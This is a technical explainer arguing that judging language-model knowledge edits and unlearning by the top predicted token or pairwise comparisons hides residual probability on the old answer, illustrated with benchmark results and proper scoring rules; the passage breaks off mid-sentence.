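# Why judging model edits by the top predicted token misleads safety evaluation

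## Model edits and the probabilities they change

An edit to a language model is a deliberate change that developers make to its behaviour after training. They may want to correct an outdated fact, delete a private person's records, remove knowledge that would help someone build a weapon, or stop the model from doing something harmful. Retraining from scratch on better data could achieve most of this, but it costs too much to repeat for every correction, so researchers have developed cheaper methods that alter the existing model. They usually check such a method by asking the edited model the old question and seeing whether its top answer has changed. But the model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, and an edit can change which one is most probable while leaving considerable probability on the old one.

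### From logits to text

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given a sequence, it computes one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which usually runs to tens of thousands. A function called softmax then turns the logits into the next-token distribution, the probabilities of every possible next token:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

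Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. The exponential is positive, so no edit can reduce a token's probability to exactly zero. The probabilities sum to one, so lowering one token's probability raises the combined probability of the others. The ratio of any two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits: $p_a / p_b = e^{z_a - z_b}$.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the expected next word is "Seattle". A model that has learned this fact puts most of its probability on "Seattle" and spreads the rest over other cities and other continuations.

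To turn the distribution into text, a decoding procedure picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again until the answer is complete. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so in principle the same prompt yields the same answer every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so a token with a probability of 5% comes up about one time in twenty. Temperature divides every logit before the softmax; values below 1 concentrate probability on the leading tokens, and values above 1 spread it out. Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The probability of an answer with several tokens is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it.

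### Knowledge editing

A knowledge edit starts from a single statement made up of a subject, a relation and a new object, such as "the Space Needle", "is in" and "Paris". The developer wants the model to retrieve the new object whenever the subject and relation come up, and wants everything else to stay the same.

The best-known editor is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues built after investigating where a model stores facts. They ran GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 factual statements. They added random noise to the subject's name until the model stopped producing the correct answer, then restored internal states one at a time to see which ones brought it back. Apart from states just before the output, the ones that did were in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. Most of the effect there came from the feed-forward blocks (the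 parts of a layer that process each token's representation separately).

ROME treats one weight matrix in such a block as a lookup table. A vector that represents the subject goes in as a key, and a vector that carries what the model recalls about the subject comes out as a value. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first computes the key $k_*$ by averaging the model's activations over short texts that end in "Space Needle". It then searches by gradient descent for a value $v_*$ that makes "Paris" as probable as possible in reply to the prompt, with a penalty that discourages changes in how the model completes "Space Needle is a". The last step writes the pair into the matrix $W$:

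$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T$$

$C$, estimated from Wikipedia, summarises how keys vary in ordinary text, and $\Lambda$ is a vector that ensures $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$. This change stores the new pair while disturbing the other entries as little as possible, in the least-squares sense.

The search for the value optimizes for a high probability of "Paris". Its objective has no term for "Seattle", whose probability falls only because all the probabilities must sum to one. How far it falls depends on how close the search brings the probability of "Paris" to one, and on how well the result generalizes to prompts the search did not use.

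ROME writes one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which can write thousands. MEMIT divides each change among several layers (six in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters) and solves for all the new facts at once, balancing them against what the layers already store. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the intended answer was the model's top prediction for 96.7% of the edited facts, compared with 21.0% when the researchers applied ROME to the facts one after another. Editing methods can also target a model's moral judgements about actions, as *CounterMoral* (2026) does with ROME.

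### Unlearning

Unlearning aims to make a model behave as though a set of data, called the forget set, had never been in its training data. The developer supplies no new fact, but trains the model further using the forget set and usually a retain set, data on which it should perform as before.

Ordinary training lowers a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token. Gradient ascent, the crudest way to unlearn, raises that loss on the forget set. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that performance on everything else quickly drops to zero and the output turns to gibberish, because gradient ascent keeps pushing at full strength even after the model gives the forget set a low probability. Three widely used methods try to avoid this collapse.

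Gradient difference couples the ascent with ordinary training on the retain set, minimising the retain loss minus the forget loss.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues proposed, treats each answer $y$ in the forget set as an example of what not to write in reply to its prompt $x$. It minimises the average of

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

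where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the probability under the original model and $\beta$ a positive constant. Once the ratio gets close to zero the loss is nearly flat and the push fades, so the model falls apart much more slowly.

The loss used in representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) does not include output probabilities. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) designed the method in *The WMDP Benchmark*. One term of the loss pushes the model's internal activations on hazardous text towards a fixed random vector, which is scaled up to make the activations hard for later layers to process. A second term keeps activations on harmless text near their original values. RMU remains a standard baseline, for example in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026).

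These objectives constrain the next-token distribution differently. ROME's objective raises the probability of a target answer. Gradient difference and NPO lower the probability of a target answer but don't determine where that probability goes. RMU's objective doesn't specify an answer to raise or lower. Two models can both stop giving the old answer and still differ greatly in what replaces it.

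Model editing and unlearning overlap. In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat unlearning as an edit whose new object is a refusal such as "I don't know", and found that some recent editors used this way compete well with standard unlearning methods. In *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hossain and Kagal (2025) also used editing for unlearning, with several kinds of target, but they note that editors are designed to redirect a prompt to a new target, not to remove the information. This difference matters a lot when the information is a home address, though hardly at all when it is an outdated fact.

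### Steering

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. At a chosen layer, the developer replaces the activations $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is a direction associated with some behaviour and $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the change. A common way to find $v$ is to take the average activations on prompts that bring out the behaviour and subtract the average on prompts that do not. The effect lasts as long as the developer keeps adding the vector.

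MEMIT includes a similar step. It first looks for a vector that, when added to one hidden state, makes the model produce the new object, and then works out weight changes that reproduce the addition. Unlike MEMIT, steering usually targets a disposition, such as flattering the user or refusing requests. A disposition can be expressed in many different wordings, so there may be no single old answer to watch.

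### The test sets

Five collections of questions and texts supply much of the evidence on knowledge editing and unlearning.

- zsRE (short for zero-shot relation extraction) is a question-answering set of real-world facts. The version that Meng and colleagues used to test ROME has 10,000 records, each with a fact to insert, a rewording of it, and an unrelated fact that the edit should leave alone.
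- CounterFact, which they introduced in the same paper, holds 21,919 records built on false statements that the model at first finds less probable than the truth. It adds prompts about similar subjects, to show whether an edit spills over onto neighbours.
- TOFU, from Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, consists of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers each. Researchers teach a model about all of them and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20. Since the authors do not exist, it is also possible to train a comparison model that has certainly never met the forgotten ones.
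- MUSE uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, check six things with it: whether the model still recites the text, still knows the contents, still betrays that it trained on them, keeps its other abilities, and copes with large and with repeated removal requests.
- WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) has 3,668 four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Li and colleagues wrote them about precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge, so that they could publish the test without publishing the danger.

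These benchmarks are all still in use. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, describe zsRE as widely used, and *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models. Many of the headline scores depend on which answer is most probable, or on whether one answer is more probable than another.

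### Why safety evaluation leans on them

A company deciding whether to release a model, or a regulator checking that the company has honoured a deletion request, wants to know whether particular information is gone from the model. European and Californian privacy law give people a right to have their data deleted, and Zhang and colleagues list social security numbers among the things a model can reproduce from its training data. For weapons-related knowledge, Li and colleagues, the WMDP group, point out that the main safeguard is to train models to refuse, and that attackers can get around refusals with carefully built prompts. Unlearning appeals to them because a model that lacks the knowledge cannot reveal it even when an attack succeeds. A model that still has the knowledge but ranks another answer higher does not offer this protection.

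The WMDP Benchmark states that a model with a low score on WMDP likely lacks the knowledge it would need to help with malicious use. It does not claim that a high score means a model can help, since a model may know the components of a weapon and be unable to put them together. The case for safety therefore depends on a low score, and the score measures how often the correct option gets the highest logit of the four.

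In these cases, a single failure can do lasting harm. A corrected fact that reverts one time in fifty makes the model slightly unreliable, but if a deleted identity number reappears that often, anyone who asks enough times will get it, and the disclosure can't be undone. Sometimes the model can cause harm without stating the content. Lee and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic model trained on patients' records, where evidence that a particular person's record was in the training data would be enough to link that person to the disease.

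### Residual probability

Residual probability is the probability an edited model still assigns to the answer or behaviour that the edit was meant to remove. For a prompt $x$ and an old answer $y_{\text{old}}$, it is $P_{\text{edited}}(y_{\text{old}} \mid x)$. For a behaviour, it is the total probability of all responses that display that behaviour.

Suppose a model originally gives "Seattle" a probability of 70% after the Space Needle prompt, and two developers each edit it to answer "Paris". These figures are invented and treat each city as a single token. The first edited model gives "Paris" 96% and "Seattle" 0.1%, while the second gives "Paris" 46% and "Seattle" 41%. Under greedy decoding, both models always answer "Paris", so they get the same score on a test based only on the top token. But the logit of "Paris" exceeds that of "Seattle" by about 6.9 in the first model and only about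 0.12 in the second. Plain sampling from the second model would still produce "Seattle" about two times in five.

Researchers have recognised this problem for some time. Meng and colleagues, introducing MEMIT, acknowledge that making the new answer more probable than the old one edits a memory only "at a superficial level". Maini and colleagues use the phrase "illusion of forgetting" for a model that starts to answer wrongly under greedy decoding but gives the old answer the same probability as before. Li and colleagues, comparing editing and unlearning, still define an edit as successful if the model's output equals the new target, and unlearning as successful if the output does not equal the old answer. They add that unlearning should ideally approximate retraining without the data, which is a much stricter standard. But any other output meets their formal condition for unlearning, even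 one that is only slightly more probable than the old answer.

A changed top answer proves that another token's logit now exceeds the old one's on the prompt the evaluator used. The evaluator needs further evidence to claim that the old answer has become rare or that the model no longer holds the knowledge behind it.

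## What top-token and pairwise metrics record

Suppose a developer edits a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris, the edit that *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (2023) uses to explain CounterFact's scores. Two editing methods produce two different models. Given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", they predict the next word as follows (the numbers are invented, and each answer counts as one token):

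- Model A gives Rome 0.55, Paris 0.40 and five other cities 0.01 each.
- Model B gives Rome 0.55 and 450 other answers, Paris among them, 0.001 each.

Paris is 400 times as probable in Model A as in Model B, so a developer who wants to remove the old answer should much prefer Model B. Researchers usually check edits and unlearning with one of four tests, and both models pass all four.

### Token-by-token matching

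With zsRE, evaluators usually check whether the new answer is the model's top prediction. Meng and colleagues, testing ROME, gave each edit a score of

$$\mathbb{I}\left[o^* = \operatorname{argmax}_o P_{G'}(o)\right]$$

Here $o^*$ is the new answer, $P_{G'}$ is the edited model's distribution, and argmax picks the answer with the highest probability. The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Rome has the highest probability in both models, so both score 1.

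For answers of several tokens, evaluators normally use teacher forcing. They feed the model the prompt followed by the correct answer, and check at each position whether the model's top prediction is the next token of that answer. The score for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $m$ tokens is the share of positions that match:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \mathbb{I}\left[\operatorname{argmax}_v\, p(v \mid x, y_{<t}) = y_t\right]$$

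A model that gets three tokens out of four right scores 0.75. If its first token is wrong, the evaluator supplies the right one before the model predicts the next, so one mistake can't lead to another.

Teacher forcing gives a model credit for tokens that have little to do with the fact. Liu and colleagues point out that after "Massachusetts" a model will probably continue with "Institute of Technology", whatever the question was. They measured the effect on an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 2,000 zsRE questions. When the model answered freely, about a third of its answers agreed with the dataset's, as judged by another language model. The teacher-forced score was 40.6% on those questions and 37.6% on the rest, so it barely distinguished facts the model knew from facts it didn't.

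Requiring every token of the answer to match removes the partial credit. It also lowered the scores to 0.5% and 0.0%, because a chat model rarely answers with the dataset's exact string, even when its answer is correct.

Either way, the evaluator records a yes or no for each position and discards the probabilities. The calculation doesn't use the old answer.

### The pairwise test

CounterFact comes with both the old answer $o^c$ and the new answer $o^*$, and an edit succeeds if

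$$P_{G'}(o^*) > P_{G'}(o^c)$$

Model A passes because 0.55 is more than 0.40, and Model B because 0.55 is more than 0.001. Unlike the argmax test, this test uses the probability of the old answer, but it records only which probability is larger. The ROME paper also defined a more informative measure, the average of $P_{G'}(o^*) - P_{G'}(o^c)$. This magnitude separates the models, since it is 0.15 for Model A and 0.549 for Model B.

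The pairwise test also leaves out every token except the two it compares. A model that gave Rome a probability of 0.02, Paris 0.01 and other words the remaining 0.97 would pass, even though it would not answer "Rome" under greedy decoding.

When two answers differ in length, the result can depend on how they are compared. Some evaluators compare the probabilities of the complete answers. Others, in the version that Liu and colleagues describe, compare the average likelihood per token. Take a one-token answer with a probability of 0.10 and a four-token answer whose first token has a probability of 0.02 and whose other three have 0.99 each. The complete four-token answer has a probability of about 0.019, a fifth of the one-token answer's. But its average per token (the geometric mean, which is what averaging log probabilities gives) is about 0.37, so it scores higher on the averaged comparison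 because the three predictable tokens raise the average despite the improbable first one.

### Choosing among four options

On WMDP's four-option questions, the letter with the highest logit counts as the model's answer, and unlearning aims for a low score.

Suppose the question about the Eiffel Tower has Rome, Paris, Madrid and Berlin as lettered options, and the letters' probabilities are in the same proportions as the cities' probabilities above. (In practice they might not be, since seeing the options can change a model's prediction.) Both models choose Rome. When the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 100% over the four options, Paris has 41% in Model A and 0.2% in Model B, but the evaluator records only that neither model chose Paris.

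The test result also depends on which wrong options are listed. If London replaced Rome, Model A would choose Paris, with 0.40 against 0.01 for each of the others, and the test would expose the leftover knowledge. In Model B, the four options would tie.

Accuracy over a whole test can understate or overstate how strongly a model favors the correct answers. On a four-option test, a model that gave the correct option a probability of 48% and one wrong option 50% on every question would score zero, even though it ranked the correct option far above the other two. If it instead gave the correct option 28% and each wrong option 24%, it would score 100%, even though its probabilities were nearly uniform. A score near 25% after unlearning, which matches random guessing, could mean that the model now gives the four options similar probabilities, or that the correct option is a close second on most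 of the questions it gets wrong.

### Generating text and matching strings

The remaining method lets the model write a fixed number of tokens and searches the text for the new answer or one of its accepted spellings. Two newer collections of editing tests, MQuAKE and RippleEdits, use it. With greedy decoding, Models A and B both write "Rome" and pass.

Generated text comes closest to what a user would see, since the model has to continue from its own tokens. But it omits the alternatives at every step, so a word that ranked first with probability 0.55 looks the same as one that ranked first with probability 0.99.

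String matching also makes mistakes. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, had people rate 200 examples. In one example, the prompt was "Alcide De Gasperi worked in" and the expected answer was Rome. The model wrote about the Italian Parliament and, three sentences later, said that De Gasperi was born in Rome. String matching counted this as a match. At 24 tokens, it agreed with the raters on about 88% to 92% of examples, depending on the dataset. False matches became more common once the text ran past about 30 tokens.

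### What a pass guarantees

How much probability can the old answer keep while an edit still passes? Call the new answer's probability $p$ and the old answer's $r$. A pass on either the argmax or the pairwise test means that $r < p$. The two can't add up to more than one, so $r \le 1 - p$. Together these give

$$r < \tfrac{1}{2}$$

and nothing tighter, since $p$ could be 0.501 and $r$ 0.499. The same limit holds for text that a model generates greedily. At the first token where the old answer departs from the generated text, the old answer's token is not the top one, so (ties aside) its probability is below one half, and the probability of the complete old answer can only be lower. In the four-option test, the limit applies to the correct option's share of the total for the four letters.

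A developer who reports a pass on one of these tests has shown that the old answer has a probability below 50% on that prompt. Model A's old answer is well below that limit.

### How the choice of test changes the ranking

The four tests are not interchangeable, and it matters which one a paper uses. Pohl and colleagues applied several scoring methods to the same edited models. They compared MEMIT with three other editors: LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights; an in-context editor, which writes the new facts into the prompt and leaves the model alone; and a retrieval editor, which adds only the four stored facts most similar to the question. Each editor handled 16 facts at a time. These are the scores for GPT-J on CounterFact:

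| Scoring method | MEMIT | LoRA | In-context | Retrieval | No edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 0.866 | 0.688 | 0.794 | 0.800 | 0.614 |
| Token-by-token argmax | 0.312 | 0.356 | 0.391 | 0.365 | 0.095 |
| Generation and matching | 0.462 | 0.442 | 0.511 | 0.505 | 0.200 |

MEMIT ranks first of the four editors on the pairwise test, which its developers used on this dataset. It ranks last by argmax and third by generation. The paper's text also puts it last by generation, but LoRA is slightly lower in the table. MEMIT's three rankings were the same on GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model.

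The gap between 0.866 and 0.312 implies that on roughly half of the test prompts or more, the wanted answer beat its rival but some third continuation was the top token. The pairwise test can't detect this because it compares only two answers.

The unedited model scores high apparently because the scores average over all of CounterFact's test prompts, including some about neighbouring subjects, where the original answer is still correct. An unedited model passes most of those. MEMIT's 0.866 is therefore better read as an improvement of about 0.25 over no editing. Both models are also small and old by current standards, and Pohl and colleagues call the work preliminary.

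Switching from the pairwise test to argmax would not make the evaluation any stricter about the old answer, and Model A passes both tests equally easily. Argmax is stricter only about the new answer, which has to beat every other token in the vocabulary instead of just one.

### Separating teacher forcing from the argmax

The best-known criticism of how researchers evaluate edits concerns a different problem. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that edits succeeded 38.5% of the time under conditions closer to real use, compared with the 96.8% reported in earlier evaluations. They built a test set called QAEdit from three question-answering datasets, took the questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had got wrong, edited in the right answers one at a time, and asked again. The 38.5% is an average over six editing methods. The best, a fine-tuning method called FT-M,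 reached 61.1%, while GRACE, which stores edits in an added module, reached 1.2%.

This looks like evidence against argmax metrics, but both evaluations decode greedily, so the argmax can't explain the difference. The evaluations differ in four other respects:

- whether the prompt includes task instructions or only the bare question
- whether the model continues from the correct tokens or from its own
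- whether the output stops at the length of the correct answer or at a natural stopping point
- whether the score is the share of matching tokens or the verdict of a language model acting as judge

Yang and colleagues isolated these differences with 3,000 QAEdit questions on Llama-3-8B. The table puts their results in sequence to show how the score falls. Each row keeps the changes in the rows above it, and the figures are percentages.

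| Conditions | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier evaluation | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Task instructions in the prompt | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| Model continues from its own tokens | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Language model judges the answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| Output runs to a natural stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

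Making the model continue from its own tokens lowers ROME's score by 7.9 points, and letting it run to a natural stop lowers it by 22.7. The published abstract calls teacher forcing the most severe problem because it leaks both the content and the length of the correct answer. That is fair if teacher forcing includes the length, but most of ROME's drop comes from the length rather than the leaked tokens. The size of each drop also depends on the order of the changes. With bare questions, continuing from its own tokens lowers ROME's score by only 1.8 points, while natural stopping lowers it by 47.6.

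In failures at the last step, the edited models tended to give the right answer and then keep going. One answered "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and kept repeating the name. Another, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, correctly answered "April 1st" but continued with "ends at noon on April 2nd".

These results are a good reason to distrust the older success rates, but they do not measure residual probability, because the realistic evaluation still scores one greedy answer per question. When an edit fails, the output could be the old mistake, a new mistake, or the right answer followed by nonsense, and all three receive the same score. An editor could also score well and still leave a distribution like Model A's.

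### Editing papers in late 2026

Researchers know about the criticism but still use the scores. *KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) cites the criticism of teacher forcing, but its main measure is teacher-forced token accuracy, with a free-generation test in an appendix. KLOD is a fine-tuning method that stops raising the new answer's probability once it reaches a set level (0.85 in the main experiments) and is designed to keep the probabilities of all other tokens in their original proportions.

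After 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, KLOD scored 99.70% on the edited prompts, and an existing fine-tuning method called LocFT-BF scored 99.77%. Jeong and colleagues also removed the new answer from the distribution, rescaled the rest, and used KL divergence to measure how far it had moved from the original. KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. It was 0.147 for KLOD and 8.967 for LocFT-BF, so LocFT-BF had changed the rest of the distribution much more, even though the two methods' scores were almost the same.

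A low divergence here may be a sign that the old answer remains, and it is not evidence that the answer has gone. Imagine that Paris had a probability of 0.90 before such an edit and Rome almost none. If the edit raised Rome to exactly 0.85 and left the other tokens in their old proportions, Paris would keep about 0.135. This figure is calculated from assumed probabilities, since Jeong and colleagues do not report the old answer's probability. But a model that kept 0.135 on Paris and one that kept nothing would get the same score for that edit.

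The free-generation test also shows that teacher forcing is sometimes harmless. On 500 of the edited prompts, KLOD's greedy answers exactly matched the new answer 99.6% of the time. Only 40 of the 3,000 CounterFact answers had more than one token, and a one-token answer has no earlier tokens for the evaluator to leak. In zsRE, 77% of the answers had more than one token, so teacher forcing could inflate scores more there.

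The pairwise test is also in use. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) defines its CounterFact scores this way. So does *FisherEdit* (2026), by Yang, Fu and colleagues, a different group from the one behind QAEdit. FisherEdit is an editor that restricts changes to the weights that matter most for a model's general behaviour, and its evaluation uses the version of the test that averages over tokens. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it scored 99.90%, and AlphaEdit, the strongest of the older methods in the comparison, scored 99.79%, a difference of one edit out of 975. The paper describes this measure as close to saturated and uses the other scores to compare the two methods. Because nearly every edit by both methods passes, an evaluator can't use this score to tell which leaves less of the old answer behind.

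### The case for top-token metrics

Researchers use these metrics because they take little compute, different laboratories can reproduce each other's numbers, and readers can understand the results without training in statistics. The metrics also describe what a system does if it decodes greedily.

Top-token and pairwise metrics are quick to compute. In the FisherEdit experiments, evaluation took a little over five minutes of a 53-minute run on a single GPU. But speed is a weak reason to discard the probabilities, because the tests already compute them. A pairwise test computes the likelihood of both answers before comparing them, so saving the old answer's likelihood requires no extra computation. An argmax test computes the full distribution at each position, which includes the old answer's probability if that answer is a single token. Scoring a longer answer takes one more pass through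 the model.

Reproducibility is a better argument against sampling a handful of answers than against recording probabilities. Neither finding the top token nor reading off the probability of "Paris" involves random draws. When two tokens are nearly tied, the probability is the more stable measure, because small rounding differences between machines can change which token comes first, and turn a pass into a fail, while barely changing the probabilities.

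A result like "97% of edits succeeded" is simple but easy to misread, because the figure depends partly on the test. MEMIT scored 0.866, 0.312 or 0.462 on the same prompts, depending on the scoring method. "Succeeded" also suggests that the old answer is gone. The average residual probability of the old answer, which would be 40% for Model A and 0.1% for Model B, is just as short to report and avoids this problem.

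The strongest argument for top-token metrics comes from greedy decoding. If a product always takes the top token, and users ask exactly the question that the evaluator tested, then Models A and B behave identically and the 0.40 on Paris never affects the output. For that system and that question, the top token is the right thing to measure. But the argument only supports metrics computed on text that the model generates by itself. It doesn't support the pairwise test, because a third token may rank above the two being compared. It also doesn't support teacher forcing for answers of several tokens, because teacher forcing supplies the correct earlier tokens, while a deployed model continues from its own.

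Users also phrase questions in ways that the evaluator didn't try. The logit for "Rome" is higher than the logit for "Paris" by about 0.32 in Model A and 6.3 in Model B. Any change of wording that shifts the difference by more than 0.32 towards "Paris" brings the old answer back in Model A, even under greedy decoding. Model B would need a shift about twenty times as large. In the QAEdit experiments, adding task instructions to the prompt was enough to lower GRACE's score from 99.8% to 41.2% with everything else unchanged, though the researchers did not record how often the old mistakes returned. Many systems also don't decode greedily. Meng and colleagues, introducing MEMIT, describe language models as generating text by sampling from the distribution.

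A different defence is that models like Model A may be rare. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, scored edits by how much of the available probability the new answer gained:

$$S = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

where both probabilities belong to the new answer. Rearranging gives $1 - p_{\text{after}} = (1 - S)(1 - p_{\text{before}})$, so everything other than the new answer, including the old one, shares at most $1 - S$. ROME averaged 99% on GPT-J at its usual layer, which leaves an average of no more than 1% for the old answer. This is good evidence that a strong editor can clear out almost all of the old probability on the prompt it edits.

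The 99% average covers 652 facts that GPT-J already knew, tested on the prompts that ROME optimised for. A few of those edits could still have left a lot of probability on the old answer. The score also doesn't always separate good edits from bad ones. If Rome's probability started near zero, Models A and B both get 0.55, because the formula ignores where the rest of the probability goes. The score is reassuring only when it is close to 1. Still, because Hase and colleagues recorded a probability, they could show that the old answer's probability averaged at most about 1%. From the pass rate alone, they could have shown only that it was at most 50% after each successful edit.

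## How scoring rules grade the whole distribution

Weather forecasting has a similar problem. If one forecaster gives rain a 51% chance, another gives it 99%, and it rains, a count of correct predictions gives them equal credit. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a grade that uses the stated probability. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit him as the first to look for a grade that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". Statisticians call such grades scoring rules and now have a general theory of them. The theory applies to language models because a next-token distribution is a forecast of the next token.

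### Proper and strictly proper rules

A scoring rule is a function $S(P, y)$ that takes a stated distribution $P$ and the actual outcome $y$ and returns a number. The standard reference is Gneiting and Raftery's *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a 2005 technical report that became a 2007 journal article. They treat the number as a reward, while Waghmare and Ziegel treat it as a penalty, which changes only the sign. The log and Brier formulas below are penalties, so lower is better.

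If outcomes follow a true distribution $Q$, the expected penalty for stating $P$ is

$$S(P, Q) = \sum_y Q(y)\, S(P, y)$$

A rule is proper if $S(Q, Q) \le S(P, Q)$ for every $P$ and $Q$, so no distribution has a better expected score than the true distribution $Q$. It is strictly proper if equality holds only when $P = Q$, so every other distribution has a worse expected score.

Suppose 70% of texts containing "The Eiffel Tower is in" continue with "Paris" and 30% with "France". The table shows four grades for each of three unedited models, averaged over those texts. Higher is better for the first two grades, and lower is better for the two losses.

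| Probability of Paris / France | Top-answer accuracy | Average probability of the actual word | Log loss | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 / 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.504 | 0.685 | 0.492 |
| 0.70 / 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.580 | 0.611 | 0.420 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.696 | 1.389 | 0.588 |

All three models have "Paris" as their top answer, so all three are right 70% of the time. Gneiting and Raftery call this the zero-one score and classify it as proper but not strictly proper, which means the true distribution gets the best possible accuracy, but so does any other distribution with the same top answer. More test data can't separate the model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.51 from the one that gives it 0.99, because their expected scores are identical.

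The pairwise test has the same weakness. It is the zero-one score applied to two answers.

### Raw probability

Replacing the top-token grade with the average probability a model gave to the word that actually came next can reward overconfidence. In the table, this grade ranks the overconfident third model first, ahead of the accurate second model. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that the expected score is highest for a model that puts all its probability on the most frequent outcome. Gneiting and Raftery call this grade the linear score and show that it is not proper.

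The rescaled score that Hase and colleagues used for ROME is also linear in the new answer's probability. It has the form of a meteorologist's skill score, the improvement over a reference forecast divided by the largest possible improvement. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper.

For an ordinary knowledge edit, this does little harm. The edit has one intended answer, so $Q$ puts all its probability there, and the raw probability is highest when $P$ does the same. Raw probability also accurately describes the model, as in "the old answer still has a probability of 40%", whether or not 40% would be a sound grade.

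The probability of a single answer is a poor measure of an edit when a question has several acceptable answers. Qiu, Hakso and colleagues (2026) point out in *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* that doctors who see the same case often give several plausible diagnoses. An editor that maximises the likelihood of one diagnosis suppresses the others, so an evaluator who ranked editors by the probability of the most common diagnosis would put the most suppressive editor first.

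### The log score and the Brier score

The two best-known strictly proper rules are the log score and the Brier score:

$$S_{\log}(P, y) = -\log P(y)$$

$$S_{\text{Brier}}(P, y) = \sum_j \left(p_j - \mathbb{I}[j = y]\right)^2$$

Here $p_j$ is the probability of answer $j$, and the logarithm is natural. The log score is zero if the model gave the outcome a probability of one, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The Brier score runs from 0 to 2, and reaches 2 only when the model put all its probability on one wrong answer.

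In machine learning, the log score is called cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood, and language models are trained on it. The supplement to *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) explains that any strictly proper scoring rule, including the Brier score, could be the training objective.

Each rule comes with its own measure of distance between distributions. Even a perfect model pays a penalty when the outcome is uncertain, because it can't know which word will come next. Waghmare and Ziegel subtract that unavoidable part and call the remainder the rule's divergence:

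$$d(P, Q) = S(P, Q) - S(Q, Q)$$

For the log score this gives

$$d(P, Q) = -\sum_y Q(y)\log P(y) + \sum_y Q(y)\log Q(y) = \sum_y Q(y)\log\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}$$

which is the KL divergence of $P$ from $Q$. For the Brier score, the expected penalty works out to $\sum_j p_j^2 - 2\sum_j p_j q_j + 1$. Its value at $P = Q$ is $1 - \sum_j q_j^2$, and the difference is the squared distance:

$$d(P, Q) = \sum_j (p_j - q_j)^2$$

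Swapping $P$ and $Q$ changes the KL divergence but leaves the squared distance the same, so anyone who reports KL divergence has to say which distribution came first.

In the Eiffel Tower example, the unavoidable part of the loss equals the second model's loss, which is 0.611 under the log score and 0.420 under the Brier score. The divergences are 0.074 and 0.072 for the first model, and 0.778 and 0.168 for the third.

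Some log loss is unavoidable, and the amount depends on the prompt, so an average log loss of 0.6 on one set of questions is not necessarily worse than 0.4 on another. Gneiting and Raftery advise comparing scores only when they come from the same set of cases. For model edits, that means the same prompts and target answers.

Every strictly proper scoring rule gives the true distribution the best expected score. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that two such rules may still rank imperfect forecasts differently, even with unlimited data, and that evaluators should therefore choose a rule that suits their purpose. Neither of the two best-known rules is very well suited to checking that an edit has removed an old answer.

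### Scoring Models A and B

Models A and B from the previous section both give Rome, the new answer, a probability of 0.55. Model A gives Paris 0.40 and five other cities 0.01 each, while Model B gives 0.001 to each of 450 other answers, including Paris.

Take Rome as the outcome. The log loss is $-\log 0.55 = 0.598$ for both models, so it doesn't separate them either. The Brier losses are

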